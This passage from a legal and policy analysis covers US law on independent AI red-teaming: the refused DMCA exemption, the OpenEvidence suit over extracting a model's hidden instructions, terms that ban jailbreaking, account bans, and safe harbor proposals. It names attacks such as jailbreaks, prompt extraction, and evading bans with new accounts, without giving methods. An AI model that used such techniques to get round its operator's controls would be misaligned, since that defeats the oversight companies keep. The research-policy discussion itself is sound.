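The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the researchers in a letter that April. It argued that good-faith research on AI could reveal undisclosed collection of personal data, and systems that are unsafe or inaccurate in the uses they are sold for. The section's prosecutors also enforce the CFAA, so their support weakens any suggestion that the exemption would have mainly helped criminals. NTIA also favored an exemption, modeled on the one for security research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

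### Why the Register refused

Shira Perlmutter, then the Register, recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian followed the recommendation. Perlmutter accepted that the trustworthiness of AI matters, but found that the harms supporters described "arise from third-party control of online platforms", not from Section 1201.

The Librarian can lift only Section 1201's ban on circumvention, so an exemption would not have stopped companies from closing researchers' accounts, limiting the number of questions a user may ask, or banning adversarial testing in their terms. Those barriers would remain even if Congress repealed Section 1201. Perlmutter suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to act.

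The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which contains Perlmutter's full recommendation, stresses that a refusal is "not based on a policy determination" about the merits of an activity. Petitioners had not met a legal and evidentiary standard, and could try again in three years with more evidence.

This reasoning is sound for chatbots, but it does not fit AI built into devices that people own. The owner of a camera, car or toy with an encrypted model inside can study it without relying on an online platform, but has to break the encryption, which Section 1201 makes risky. A future petition about such devices would answer Perlmutter's main objection, though the petitioners would still need examples of research that the ban had stopped.

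### A partial win?

Some advocates saw a benefit in the refusal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* argues that the Office refused the exemption partly because Section 1201 "simply does not apply" to several common research techniques. If a company threatens to sue over one of these techniques, the researcher can now cite the Office's analysis in reply.

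Researchers who petition for an exemption from Section 1201 have to argue that the law probably forbids their work. If the Register of Copyrights concludes that it does not, they lose the petition, but that conclusion may help them more than an exemption would. An exemption expires after three years and comes with conditions, whereas conduct outside the statute needs no permission.

The sentence about third-party control explains what caused the researchers' problems, but it does not establish that every way around a platform's controls is lawful. Perlmutter was ruling on the evidence in one proceeding, and a judge in a private lawsuit would interpret the statute independently. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy writes that researchers who use only these techniques "may not be liable", and warns that other techniques could still violate Section 1201 or the hacking laws.

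Companies can also still bring such claims. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical. It alleged that Pathway had used crafted prompts to extract the hidden instructions that guide OpenEvidence's model, and included a claim under Section 1201. These are only allegations, and Pathway was a commercial rival, not an academic. But OpenEvidence sued four months after the supposed partial win, and an independent researcher facing a similar complaint would have to pay a lawyer to answer it.

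### The 2027 cycle

The next round is under way, and the computer scientists Blaze and Bellovin were among those who petitioned to renew the security research exemption. On October 28, 2026, the Copyright Office announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Security research is among those to be renewed, according to Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*. Unless the Register or the Librarian changes position, that exemption will continue until October 2030 in its present form, which does not mention bias or other harms from AI.

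The Office also received 25 petitions for new or wider exemptions. It sorted these, along with the disputed one on medical devices, into ten classes. Gayed names six of the ten, none of them about AI research: captioning, disc playback, removing viewer-tracking software from smart TVs, video games (two classes), and repair.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives the timetable for all ten. Supporters must submit evidence by December 7, 2026, opponents by February 22, 2027, and those replying by March 22. New petitions were due by August 24, 2026, so anyone who wants an AI research exemption but missed that deadline will normally have to wait for the cycle that ends in 2030.

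The notice does help some people who build AI. Two existing exemptions let researchers at nonprofit universities break the locks on films and e-books to analyze them in bulk. When publishers raised concerns about AI, the Office replied that compiling "AI model training data sets" is allowed. A university researcher who meets the conditions may therefore break the lock on a library of e-books to train a model, but has no such permission to break the lock on a finished model to test it for bias.

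Congress could change who makes these decisions. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 6028, which would move powers from the Library of Congress to the Register of Copyrights. Writing for EFF, Mullin (2026) criticized the bill in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*. The bill would not by itself legalize any research.

### Two of the test cases

Section 1201 poses little legal risk to researchers who write adversarial prompts. They use accounts the company gave them and enter prompts through the ordinary chat window, so they don't break a lock to reach the model. The law protects only locks on copyrighted works, and a model's refusal to answer generally isn't such a lock. The text it blocks doesn't exist until the model generates it, and text generated without a human author generally gets no copyright.

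The risk rises if the prompts aim to extract existing material. A company's hidden instructions to its model may be long and original enough for copyright, which makes OpenEvidence's theory at least arguable. But when a prompt gets a model to recite a copyrighted novel from its training data, the filter meant to block the recitation belongs to the AI company. Unless the novelist authorized that filter, it is hard to describe it as a lock that operates with the copyright owner's authority.

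The engineer with the camera is in a much weaker position, because extracting a key and decrypting a file without permission is close to the statute's definition of circumvention. The manufacturer might struggle to claim copyright in the model's weights, which are numbers that training produces automatically. But the same encryption may also protect ordinary program code, which is clearly copyrightable.

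The security research exemption only partly fits. The engineer bought the camera lawfully and tests it offline with photographs, which endangers nobody. But the exemption requires that the work be done "solely" to find or fix a security flaw, and making more mistakes on dark-skinned faces is primarily a fairness problem. The argument would be stronger if the camera unlocked a door, because mistaking a stranger for a resident would let an intruder in. Even then, an engineer who openly aims to measure racial bias would still have trouble meeting the "solely" requirement.

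The exemption for repairing consumer devices is no better, since it is meant for making a product work as designed, and this camera may already do that.

The engineer could avoid the problem by leaving the encryption alone, showing printed photographs to the camera and recording which faces it recognizes. This would take longer and reveal less about the cause of any errors, but it would still measure the difference in error rates. If the engineer decrypts the model anyway, publishing the error rates adds little risk under Section 1201. Publishing the program that extracts the key could violate the ban on tools, and the Librarian cannot grant exemptions from that ban.

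## Terms of service, account bans and the proposed safe harbor

An engineer can keep testing a camera even if its manufacturer objects, but people who study a commercial chatbot need an account, and the company that provides it sets the conditions for keeping it. After *Van Buren* and Judge Bates's opinion, breaking those conditions is unlikely to be a federal crime by itself, but the company can still enforce them as a contract.

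### What the terms forbid

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited common kinds of safety research, such as jailbreaking (the use of adversarial prompts). Midjourney, which makes an image generator, also warned users in 2023 that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". This clause is a problem for anyone who wants to test whether the generator copies protected images.

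More recent policies allow some outside testing within narrow limits. Anthropic's disclosure policy, which Johnson quoted in January 2026, defines good-faith security research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. Researchers may do only what is "minimally required" to prove the flaw exists, and may not publicize it without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

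In March 2026 OpenAI began to pay for reports of safety problems that are not security flaws, such as hidden text on a web page that hijacks a user's AI agent. But OpenAI (2026) states that "jailbreaks are out of scope". Researchers can apply to work on jailbreaks in occasional private programs on particular harms, such as biological risks.

### What a company can win in court

A company that brings a contract claim, as LinkedIn did against hiQ, can ask for a court order to stop the research or for damages. Courts usually limit damages to losses that were foreseeable when the parties made the contract. This limit matters because a company's largest loss from an audit often comes from bad publicity.

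In July 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that monitors hate speech. CCDH had used software to collect posts from X, which the site's terms forbid, and had published reports on the harmful content it found. X said the reports had driven away advertisers and cost it millions of dollars, which it sought to recover.

At a hearing, Judge Charles Breyer told X's lawyer that the company could not recover the advertising revenue unless CCDH could have foreseen the loss when it agreed to the terms, according to MediaPost's *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers*. He dismissed the case on March 25, 2024. Courthouse News reported that he found X wanted "to have it both ways", seeking damages for harm to its reputation without taking on the burdens of a defamation claim. He also applied California's anti-SLAPP law, which protects people from meritless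 suits meant to suppress speech. The law requires X to pay CCDH's legal fees, which removes much of the threat that a weak lawsuit poses to a small organization.

X appealed. According to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*, the company argues that its claims concern "unlawful access to and scraping of X's data" and that CCDH was engaged in activism, not newsgathering. In a brief supporting CCDH, EFF (2024) and other civil liberties groups argue that a company cannot recover reputational damages merely by alleging a breach of its terms, and that California law voids contract provisions that chill speech on matters of public interest.

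The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on September 30, 2026, and had not ruled by early December, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University, joined a brief in the case. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that one judge questioned X's theory of damages and another doubted that CCDH could be liable for publishing true information.

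The court's reasoning will matter more to researchers than which side wins. If the court rules only on damages, companies will find it harder to recover lost business from critics, but they could still seek an injunction or claim direct costs. If it accepts the public policy argument, some terms restricting research will become unenforceable in California. Neither ruling would require a company to keep a critic as a customer.

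### Losing the account

In 2024, the artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus published evidence that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". During the work, Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Longpre and colleagues, including Southen, report that the company gave no refunds, that the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and that bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

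Longpre and colleagues also know of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, but withhold most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. Outsiders therefore can't check how many suspensions there were or whether the companies had other reasons for them. The paper acknowledges that its account of researchers' experiences comes from informal discussions among people who went ahead with their studies, so it leaves out anyone the rules deterred. It also describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

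The threat of account bans has affected which models people study. Much of the research used Meta's Llama models, partly because anyone could download and test them without risking a ban. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre suggested that researchers may also be deterred by the worry that breaking a company's terms will hurt their chances of working there.

Suing over a ban is difficult. The Ninth Circuit rejected a Canadian news site's claim that Meta broke their agreement by canceling the site's Facebook account. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*, the court held that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protected Meta because it was acting as a publisher. That reasoning applies less well to a chatbot, because Section 230 concerns material that other people provide and a chatbot generates its own text.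 But the chatbot's maker may not need Section 230's protection if its terms let it close any account.

### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of Cohere and the six companies above. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed evidence of an appeals process. Several companies already promised not to sue security researchers, but these promises mostly covered traditional problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher could not be sure of protection until the company had seen the findings.

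The paper asks companies to make two voluntary commitments, covering research into any flaw in a model, including outputs that the usage policy forbids.

The legal safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue over good-faith research. The company would treat such research as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA, and waive any terms that prohibit the work. The company could not be the only judge of good faith. As a reason to want this promise in writing, the paper cites OpenAI's allegation, made when it sought to dismiss *The New York Times*'s copyright suit, that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

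The technical safe harbor protects researchers' accounts, and a company could provide it in two ways. It could let universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance. Each institution would be responsible for the people it approved and would get its own access keys, so that the company could trace misuse to it. The University of Michigan has already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the company could suspend accounts first and offer an appeal afterwards, ideally with independent reviewers, published criteria and a duty to reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalized.

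Vetting gives researchers more certainty before they start a study, but the paper acknowledges that a company might choose very few partners or exclude its critics. Researchers without an institution behind them can appeal an account ban, though their study may be ruined by the time they win.

In return, researchers would accept duties that are already common in computer security:

- They test only the systems that the company has declared in scope.
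- They report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.
- They do not violate users' privacy, disrupt the service or destroy data.
- If they come across other people's data, they stop, report it and delete their copies.

An open letter published with the paper in March 2024 asked companies for both commitments and gathered more than 350 signatures. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks", but made no explicit legal promise, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

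Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), by six of the same authors, still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. It relied on the 2024 review, so it is weak evidence of what companies did after the letter. A separate survey, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), found that 44% of vendors' policies did not mention AI. Another 39% of vendors dismissed AI-related reports or had no way to receive them. It also found that vendors concentrate on technical vulnerabilities, while most real incidents involve the content models produce.

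### What protection exists in December 2026

HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, launched in January 2026, is the closest to what Longpre and colleagues proposed. It covers safety bypasses and unintended outputs as well as security flaws. HackerOne (2026) says that companies adopting it agree to refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms, and support researchers sued by third parties. Its guide for customers adds that a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith and cannot withdraw protection from research already done. Neither the safe harbor nor the guide expressly guarantees that researchers will keep their accounts.

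The framework protects researchers only if a company adopts it. HackerOne enables its older safe harbor for traditional security research by default in new programs, but customers must opt in to the AI version. Neither the launch announcement nor the guide names a company that has done so. The announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but that does not mean Anthropic has adopted the framework.

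The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as voluntary. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign its safety chapter must have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models, unless they cannot find a qualified evaluator or can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Signatories also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and disclosure. This combines the two safe harbors proposed by Longpre and colleagues, but it covers only evaluators to whom a company has given access, not every customer with an account.

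Some American developers have given selected evaluators much deeper access than any customer gets. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

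| Arrangement | Who benefits | What it protects them from | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne's framework | Anyone who tests an adopter's in-scope AI systems in good faith | Lawsuits by the adopter, and some of its terms | The adopter, through HackerOne, but only for future research |
| EU code of practice | External evaluators with access from a signatory | Legal or technical retaliation by that signatory | The signatory, by leaving the code |
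| Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements | The evaluators each company chose | Claims that their agreed work is unauthorized | The company, subject to its agreement |

State laws on advanced AI mostly regulate developers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten measures in seven states, including laws in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. The measures give large developers duties such as assessing catastrophic risks and reporting incidents, and some require audits. None makes researchers liable, and none has a safe harbor for security researchers who use an AI model to test other systems.

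Disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security research, did not ask whether the laws protect people who test the models themselves. The duties it describes for developers would not protect these people. An audit requirement, for example, helps the auditor a company hires, but it does not stop the company from banning a professor who tests its model. Michigan's bill excludes "evaluating the foundation model" from its definition of deployment, but Disclose.io reads this as protecting a laboratory that tests its own model. At the federal level, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) noted that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but did not do the same for AI safety research.

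### Objections to a safe harbor

Someone who wants instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on people's conduct, not their claimed identity, and that anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it. This works well for lawsuits, since a company can investigate before it sues. It is less convincing for account bans, because a ban can prevent someone from getting a dangerous answer, and an appeal cannot retract an answer already given. For the most dangerous subjects, vetting in advance seems necessary, even though it gives somebody the power to decide who counts as a researcher.

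Publishing a flaw can also help attackers. The usual 90 days of confidentiality comes from software security, where a company can often fix a bug in that time. But a jailbreak may have no complete fix, and the same prompt may work on a competitor's model. Disclosure rules can be stricter for the most dangerous exploits, and researchers can publish how often an attack succeeds without including the prompts. The present uncertainty is no safer. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who share sensitive findings only with close contacts, so others who could use the warning never get it.

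A company's promise does not bind prosecutors, and Longpre and colleagues accept that their proposed legal safe harbor covers only civil liability. The promise would still make some prosecutions harder. The CFAA's access offenses and Section 1201 both depend on a lack of permission, so a company that authorizes a test in advance removes something the government would have to prove. Other crimes don't depend on the company's permission. For example, testing whether an image generator will produce illegal images can be illegal even if the company allows it. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend that governments issue guidelines and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbors, by statute or by a policy like the Justice Department's.

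Third parties can still sue. GitHub, which hosts software code, reduces this risk in its program for reporting security flaws. It does not give a researcher's name to an affected third party without written permission, and it shares even anonymous details only after the third party promises not to take legal action against the researcher. An AI company could do the same when a flaw also affects its suppliers or business customers.

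### The chatbot researcher, before and after the ban

The researcher who writes adversarial prompts has broken the terms but caused little direct loss. If the company claimed that it lost sales because the study embarrassed it, Breyer's reasoning would help the researcher, at least in California. The company is much more likely to ban the researcher than to sue. HackerOne's framework would fit this research well if the company had adopted it and listed the chatbot as in scope. The EU code and the agreements with chosen evaluators would not help, because the researcher is an ordinary customer.

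Opening a second account after the ban is riskier. The company has now withdrawn permission in a direct message, so the researcher can no longer say that the terms were obscure, and a CFAA claim is stronger. Even the 2024 safe harbor proposal would not clearly protect a researcher who returns under a different email address. It would let the researcher appeal the ban and would require the company to restore the original account if the research had been in good faith.

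OpenAI's safety bounty accepts reports of ways to evade bans. A researcher who found that a new email address was enough to evade one could report that, but the program does not invite banned users to continue their studies this way. Without an appeal, the researcher can ask the company whether it has fixed the flaw, or ask a colleague to rerun the prompts, which puts the colleague's account at risk.
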